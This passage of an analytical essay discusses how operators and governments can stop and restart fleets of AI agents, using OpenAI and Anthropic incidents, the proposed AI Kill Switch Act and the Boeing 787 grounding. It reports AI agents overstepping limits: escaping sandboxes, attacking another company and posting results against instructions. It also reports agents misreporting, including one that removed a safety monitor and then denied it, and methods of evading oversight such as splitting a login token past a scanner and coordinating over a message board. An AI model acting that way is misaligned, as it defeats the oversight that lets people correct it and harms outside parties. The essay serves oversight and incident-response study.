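An hour would be far too long for a contagion that doubles every two minutes, like the hypothetical one in the outbreak comparison. Only an automatic stop could be fast enough.

### If nobody answers

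OpenAI is working on an automatic stop that would terminate an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This would remove the risk that an attack continues because staff missed a page. It would not have helped on June 27, when staff did respond.

The planned stop would also terminate work, whereas the rule for staff is to pause it. A system that acts without human judgement will sometimes be wrong, so it should freeze agents instead to preserve the evidence.

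OpenAI is also developing tools that let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or test. These categories work well when the misbehavior has a common cause. If a test contains impossible tasks, responders could stop that test everywhere, and if a model has learned a bad habit, they could stop the agents that use that model. But if the misbehavior spreads by contagion, for example through a message board, none of the three categories picks out the agents that have read the board. Responders would still need a provenance record to identify those agents, or would have to stop a much larger category that includes them.

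### Five pauses a month

Suppose a company receives 20 top-priority alerts a month and one of them is real. Staff clear 15 of the 19 false ones in time, but not the other four or the real one. A rule that pauses the fleet whenever an alert isn't cleared in time would then cause five pauses a month, four of them needless.

In this example, the half-hour check cuts needless pauses to four a month, from the 19 a company would have if it paused on every alert. An alert has a one in 20 chance of being real when it arrives, and a one in five chance if staff have failed to clear it after 30 minutes.

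Whether four needless pauses for each real incident are acceptable depends largely on how much each pause stops. In the fleet of 1,000 agents from the cost example, a one-hour suspension loses $40,000 of work, so four needless ones lose $160,000. At even odds on the cause, suspending the fleet for an hour of testing after a half-hour wait saves about $79,000 in a real incident, so the rule loses money. If a pause only cuts the shared channel, the four needless ones cost $20,000 and the real one saves about $82,000. Suspending the whole fleet is worthwhile if the real incident would have cost much more, as an attack on another company probably would.

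These calculations assume that staff keep taking the alerts seriously. In a year they would see 240 alerts, of which 12 were real, so someone who dismissed every alert unread would be right 95% of the time. Staff are more likely to start accepting weaker explanations as conclusive than to dismiss every alert deliberately, especially at night, when a pause means waking colleagues. If they wrongly cleared one real alert in four, the company would miss three real incidents a year and record them as false alarms.

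A company could test for this by staging incidents without telling the staff on duty and counting how many they clear. It should also worry if staff clear more alerts in less time with no change in their tools.

Real top-priority alerts may be much rarer than 20 a month. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that, in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert at the highest level. Nobody would grow tired of alerts that rare. But the absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor catches what it should, and IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in ordinary use.

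### The price of watching

OpenAI estimates that monitoring models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them, though the figure varies widely between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. If that share were a tenth, monitoring would add about 2% to the total.

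Monitoring can easily cost more than the needless suspensions. Suppose computing costs $10 per agent per hour, another invented figure. Monitoring 1,000 agents around the clock then costs $2,000 an hour, a fifth of their computing cost. That is about $1.46 million a month, nine times the cost of the four needless suspensions. A cheaper monitor that raised a few more false alarms might save money overall, provided it missed no more real incidents and staff didn't start dismissing its alerts.

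### Incidents below the top level

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine coding work earlier that month. In one case, security staff stopped receiving automatic alerts. In the other, the agent removed a safety monitor and then wrongly told its user that it had not. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company's finding that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

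According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), neither run stopped automatically, and neither incident received the top severity rating, the only one that pages OpenAI's security team immediately. OpenAI had also seen agents launch new work with monitoring switched off in several other cases. It said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior" and is testing whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

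The two agents ran on different models and were doing different jobs. That suggests a shared tendency rather than contagion, but two cases are not enough to tell.

If OpenAI rates incidents by the damage they do, a moderate rating may be reasonable, since neither incident is known to have caused serious damage. But the 30-minute clock starts only when an alert reaches somebody, and an agent that weakens its monitor may prevent the alerts that would have led someone to stop it later. The rating should therefore also reflect what the agent could have done unnoticed.

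Stopping the two runs and anything they had launched would have been enough if OpenAI's staff could confirm that the monitors on all its other agents still worked. If they couldn't, they would not have known which agents were safe to leave running, and a much wider stop would have been justified. OpenAI plans to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work and to automatically terminate any work that falls short. A missing monitor is a good trigger for an automatic stop because software can detect it without judging what the agent intended.

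Operators can't stop the fleet for every incident. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, the AI critic Marcus (2026) cites an Axios count of at least tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most with no known real-world harm. If one company had just 10,000 incidents spread over a year, about 27 a day, and halted its fleet for an hour each time, the fleet would never run. Marcus wants something close to this, a temporary recall of general-purpose agents until the companies can control them. His argument is stronger if the incidents share a cause that nobody has fixed, but we can't tell from the total alone whether they do.

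Known harm is too narrow a test for stopping a fleet, as one incident shows. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that people had edited about 20 times in the previous decade. The posts may have hurt nobody, but they were visible evidence that many agents could write to the outside world.

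OpenAI plans to define escalation triggers by severity. Its examples include agents trying to get around boundaries, coordinating with each other without authorisation and circumventing other companies' security. The following scale builds on those examples, but its responses are untested suggestions.

| Signal | First response |
| --- | --- |
| One agent cheats on a task without leaving its environment | Keep the fleet running and investigate |
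| An agent weakens its monitor | Stop that run and everything it launched; check the other monitors |
| Agents exchange unauthorised messages | Close the channel and stop the runs that used it |
| An agent enters another company's system | Cut outside access for all similar runs at once, then investigate |
| Unrelated runs show the same serious behaviour | Suspend every agent on that model |

In the fourth row, the operator acts before the half-hour check because the potential victim is outside the company and can't see the alert. Cutting network access needlessly also does the operator little harm if the agents can work without it.

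### Staff, executives and customers

The on-call responder is the only person certain to be available within minutes, so they need the authority to stop agents without anyone else's approval. A needless pause is usually easy to reverse. OpenAI already lets the staff it pages end the experiments involved. It also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart.

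The responder's freedom to act should depend on the fleet. For critical work such as dispatching ambulances, the operator should decide beforehand which measures one person can order and which need a second opinion.

Executives are better placed to order a stop that lasts for weeks. Forlini reports that OpenAI's two-week training pause in August was its first pause in development over safety concerns. The company's policy had already committed it to such a pause. Such commitments are useful because executives also answer for revenue and release dates, and will find reasons to continue when a deadline is near. OpenAI has a group of safety leaders that advises its executives and a board committee that oversees safety, but neither is likely to meet within half an hour of an alert.

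Many companies that run fleets rent the model from a developer such as OpenAI. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, explains that OpenAI can stop a conversation when its monitor flags a potential problem, though a flag doesn't prove wrongdoing. Some requests only produce an alert, which customers have to set up a system to receive, and others aren't covered by this monitoring. Because the review runs separately from the agent's work, the agent may already have acted by the time the conversation is stopped, and stopping it doesn't undo those actions. When an alert reports a pause, the customer still has to check that the agent has stopped.

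These stops apply to single conversations, so bad advice stays in a shared notes folder for other agents to read. Only the customer can close the folder, cancel the tasks and revoke the agents' logins, and the customer also knows best what will break if the agents stop. Customers therefore need their own way to stop the fleet, rather than relying on the supplier's. The supplier, however, could notice the same fault in the fleets of 50 customers when each customer had seen only one odd result.

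Hugging Face neither operated nor supplied the agents that attacked it. It could lock them out of its own systems but had no power to stop them. That is one reason to give governments a role.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US developers have no general duty to keep a way to shut down their models, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create that duty. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the House bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

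The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these measures once one of the following had occurred:

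- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or subverting a monitor.

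Only the second trigger requires any damage, and none requires officials to know the cause. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would have no switch of its own. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help investigators find the cause later.

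The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, most of them running on a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the test ended once the agents left the controlled environment, but the text is unclear on this point. The bill seems more likely to cover the October incidents, because they happened during two ordinary coding jobs and agents weakened the monitoring. The government might therefore be able to act on those incidents but not on the attack against another company.

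Another weakness is that companies would have 15 days to report an incident. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so its report would have been due on August 4, three weeks after the attack ended. A government order could help if an incident lasted for weeks or a company refused to stop its agents, but it can't replace a responder who acts within an hour.

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down dangerous ones. He points out that officials had to rely on an export law when they wanted to temporarily keep some of Anthropic's models from the public. Several AI safety groups support the bill.

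Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also warned that officials might misuse the power and that companies might do only the legal minimum. He is right about speed. His worry about a minimum standard is harder to assess, because companies currently have no such standard to exceed, and OpenAI took until July 29 to find and stop the last version of the model behind the attack.

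TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises a concern about businesses that depend on a model the government orders shut down. The bill partly anticipates this by telling the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version would help if the latest update caused the problem, but it might share a tendency from training or receive the same bad messages.

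On November 26, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on January 3. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

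## When can a suspended fleet restart if the cause is still unknown?

After an engineer or a government stops a fleet, someone has to decide when it can restart. The cause may still be unknown by then, and stopping the fleet does not remove it. In the deleted-files example, the first restarted agent may carry out a faulty task still in the queue, or follow advice still in the notes folder and pass it on.

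A tendency left by training is harder to remove, because every restarted copy has it. Operators can return to an earlier version of the model if they kept one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February in which Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was learning to satisfy its graders instead of doing its tasks. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from a version that didn't yet have this tendency.

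### Restarting in stages

Operators who don't know the cause can restart the fleet in stages, so that if the fault returns, it affects few agents and does little damage. The following sequence is an untested suggestion.

1. Write down what counts as misbehavior, how many clean runs each stage needs, which result stops the process and who approves the next stage.
2. Keep a copy of the shared stores as evidence, then give the agents new, empty ones and new logins. Cleaning the old notes folder would remove only the entries that somebody recognised as harmful.
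3. Start a few isolated copies from a fresh state, not from saved progress. Give them the tasks that the misbehaving agents had, and replace the delete command with one that records the request and deletes nothing.
4. Let some copies share the new notes folder while others do the same tasks in isolation. Reconnect the other channels later, one at a time.
5. Return the real permissions, starting with actions that operators can undo.
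6. Add agents in steps, for example 10, then 100, then all 1,000.

Each stage should last at least as long as the original fault took to appear. After OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, about three hours passed before an agent reached a public website, so a one-hour trial would have shown no problem.

The stopping rule could send the process back a stage after one attempted deletion outside an agent's task, and suspend the fleet again after two such attempts on unrelated tasks. Operators should write the rule before they see any results, because people under pressure to restart tend to find innocent explanations. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer.

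### What the order of restart can reveal

An isolated copy can't receive advice from other agents, so if isolated copies still try to delete archives, a common cause is likely. Trouble that appears only after operators reconnect a channel suggests contagion. Operators can learn more by running three groups on the same tasks: isolated copies, copies that share an empty notes folder, and copies that share a duplicate of the old folder.

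| Who misbehaves? | Likely explanation | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three groups, at similar rates | Common cause | The isolation has a leak |
| Both groups with a folder, but not the isolated copies | Contagion that starts afresh | The folder gives agents the means to do what they already wanted |
| Only the group with the old folder | Contagion from old notes | Somebody saved a faulty instruction there |
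| Nobody | The trigger has gone | Too few runs, or too short a trial |

The last row is the easiest to misread. Suppose contagion and a common cause are equally likely at first, and isolated copies misbehave only if there is a common cause. The table below shows how likely contagion becomes as isolated copies complete more runs without misbehaving.

| Clean isolated runs | If a common cause affects 1 run in 10 | If it affects 1 run in 50 |
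| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% | 55% |
| 30 | 96% | 65% |
| 150 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

In the example, 20 of 1,000 agents misbehaved, or one in 50, so ten clean runs would provide almost no evidence about the cause. Using the flagged agents' own tasks should raise the rate of misbehavior, so operators would need fewer runs. They can also run all 150 copies at once. If each run takes an hour, the trial adds about an hour to the suspension, or $40,000 at the earlier prices.

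Repeating the test on isolated copies doesn't help if isolation has removed the trigger. If the faulty instruction reached the agents through a download, copies cut off from that download will behave well, and the operators will wrongly conclude that the agents were spreading the fault to each other. Isolation can also be weaker than it looks. Redwood Research reports that agents in OpenAI's hacking tests were meant to run separately but noticed each other because the package store's cache listed what others had fetched.

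Some agents would pass a trial when run alone and then fail when run with others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. The first agent was already trying to complete its task, so its behaviour came from both a tendency the agents shared and another agent's prompting.

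Misbehavior by one isolated copy doesn't rule out contagion, because the behavior has to start in some copy before it can spread. Comparing the rates of misbehavior among isolated and connected copies is more informative. If 1% of isolated copies try to delete archives and 20% of connected ones do, a shared fault probably causes the first cases and the channel between copies spreads the behavior.

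### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused and restored one model before it knew about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and was being used by a limited number of staff. In one test, the model was instructed to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the test's public rules called for results on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later.

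OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on July 20 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

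Replaying old failures is a sensible test of a repair, but OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every program the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. The restored model was only one of several models, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

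### OpenAI's return after July

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that ran containers for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused research work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately for each type of work whether it could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research. On August 18, a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

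OpenAI restarted work in stages, ordered by how secure each system was and how useful the work would be. It does not describe comparing isolated agents with connected ones, so the restart could show which work was safe to resume without showing why agents had misbehaved.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. When that training resumed, the largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. The hold ended on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

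By then OpenAI had blamed the attack partly on the agents' habits, such as cheating for rewards and adopting one another's goals. After the two-week pause ended, it was still developing some of the training meant to correct these habits, including teaching agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. Until that training worked, safety depended largely on isolation and monitoring.

### The September pause

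The isolation lasted about a month. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The article's headline says that a kill switch failed. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concludes that the upgrades OpenAI made after July were insufficient. However, the model gained only limited internet access and OpenAI contained it, so the upgrades may have reduced the damage.

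OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but reports differ on why. TechSpot links the pause to the escape, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) presents it alongside incidents on federal websites during the summer.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on October 23, describes a campaign in which the company's strongest models tried to break out of offline environments and succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across isolation boundaries. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1, after an 11-day pause. According to The Straits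 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI also barred internet access.

OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A route that is harder to exploit could still exist, and the long-running model had been willing to spend an hour looking for one. There could also be an easy route whose use only the monitors would detect, and two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened its monitoring in October.

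### What Anthropic paused

After its July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. During the pause, it built a detector that can block an escape attempt before it runs, then end the task and alert a person. Both kinds of test had resumed by August 31.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the real test. It also asks them to confirm that every task is solvable, and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that it has no access. A false claim may lead a model to treat a real website as part of a simulation. These changes limit the damage and also remove some possible triggers.

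Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still paused until a person could review them, and others until a better detector was available. Anthropic had used a similar rule during a month-long freeze in April, when it flagged over 10% of its training environments and reinstated them only after repairs.

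An experiment supports repairing training environments before reusing them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations where another AI model generated the results of every action, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is strong evidence that flawed training can be a common cause, but it doesn't prove that it caused the July incidents.

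In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes one model that ran commands on a university's server after a scientific tool returned an error, and another that submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before that step. Different models misbehaved on unrelated tasks, so a shared tendency is more likely than contagion. Anthropic says its blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests. Like OpenAI's replays, those tests used cases the company already knew about.

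| What the company stopped | What had resumed |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: the long-running model | Limited internal use, before July 20 |
| OpenAI: research that ran code or used the internet, July | Some by August 18, after separate reviews |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most advanced models, September | Resumed October 1, without internet access |
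| Anthropic: cyber tests of unreleased models | Internal and external tests, by August 31 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Most reinforcement learning, by August 31 |
| Anthropic: live internet access in internal evaluations, October | Restricted until Anthropic can show that its safeguards are reliable |

### The Boeing 787

Aviation regulators once let a grounded fleet fly again without knowing the root cause of its battery failures. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston's airport. Nine days later, a battery failed on another 787 in flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Japan. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the American aircraft and other authorities followed, which left about 50 planes idle worldwide. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the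 National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, pointed out that this had happened twice in fewer than 100,000 flight hours.

Investigators found that a short circuit in one battery cell had overheated the others, but they couldn't say what had caused the short circuit. In March, the FAA approved a plan of tests that Boeing had to pass, with the pass/fail criteria set in advance. Boeing insulated the cells better, changed the charger and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents smoke and gas outside the aircraft. The FAA allowed the planes to return to service in April.

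In January 2014, a battery cell failed on a 787 parked near Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the enclosure. The NTSB's final report on the Boston fire, published late that year, still did not establish what had started the short circuit, but it did explain why the fire was so severe. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the other cells, and the FAA had not caught the error.

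### When containment can replace an explanation

The enclosure worked because engineers knew what a failing battery could do, even though they didn't know why it failed. They could build a box to handle the heat, smoke, gas and pressure, and test it. The aircraft also had other sources of power, so it could keep flying if the battery failed.

OpenAI's offline environments are the closest equivalent to the battery's enclosure, but AI agents, unlike a battery, can search for a way out. An enclosure that passes a test today will probably pass it next year, whereas a more capable model may find a way out that this year's model missed. Operators therefore have to repeat the test with every new model and keep a working way to stop the agents if the environment fails to contain them.

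Agents also have to send something out of containment to be useful. A coding agent produces software, and a mistake in that software can do harm once it leaves. Similarly, an offline environment prevents a model from attacking a website during training, but a model rewarded for cheating there will still have the habit when the company releases it. Containment can make it safe to resume the training run, but somebody still has to check what the model has learned.

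Some safeguards reduce harm without fully isolating the agents. OpenAI found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. That is less reassuring for a fleet than for a single agent. If 10% of unprotected agents would try it, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 20 who would in a fleet of 20,000, and any one of them could leave a note for the rest.

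Operators who don't know the cause can reasonably restart a fleet by limiting the consequences if they can list the serious harms, block each one whatever the cause, and test the blocks against agents trying to defeat them. An agent that tidies files on a copy of a company's data can meet these conditions, but one that sends payments to strangers probably can't, because the payments are both its useful work and the possible harm.

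### Who decides that it is safe?

In September, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. A company has some good reasons to avoid a more specific promise. It knows its systems best, a fixed checklist may miss the next kind of failure, and a detailed list of defences could help attackers.

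A company's confidence is a poor condition for a restart because nobody outside the company can verify it, and because the company loses money and time while it waits. OpenAI was confident enough to restart on July 7 and to resume training in August, and agents escaped after both decisions. OpenAI says its new incident rules cover who may approve a restart, but it has not said what evidence that person must see.

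The FAA set conditions for the 787 to fly again while the cause was still unknown. An AI company could publish how many runs must be clean and which result would stop the restart, without describing its network. It could also publish an estimate of how many flaws its escape tests had missed. If two teams search independently, the total number of flaws is roughly the product of the numbers they each find, divided by the number both find. If each team finds ten flaws and eight are the same, they have found 12 of an estimated 12.5. If only two are the same, they have found 18 of an estimated 50. Copies of one model would tend to look in the same places and make the estimate too low, so the second team should be people or a different model.

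METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these researchers should be able to run the models involved, interview staff and ask whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The 787 returned to service without a settled root cause, and some AI fleets would never restart if they had to wait for one.

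A more practical rule would let outsiders watch the restart tests and repeat some of them. The reviews so far have come too late for that. METR and Redwood each placed a researcher at OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to examine its monitoring, mainly as it was when they arrived. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and could redact the public summary, which appeared on October 22, three weeks after training resumed. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

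Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for an initial eight weeks to investigate the July incidents. Anthropic was still planning that review on August 31, when it announced that its cyber tests had resumed.
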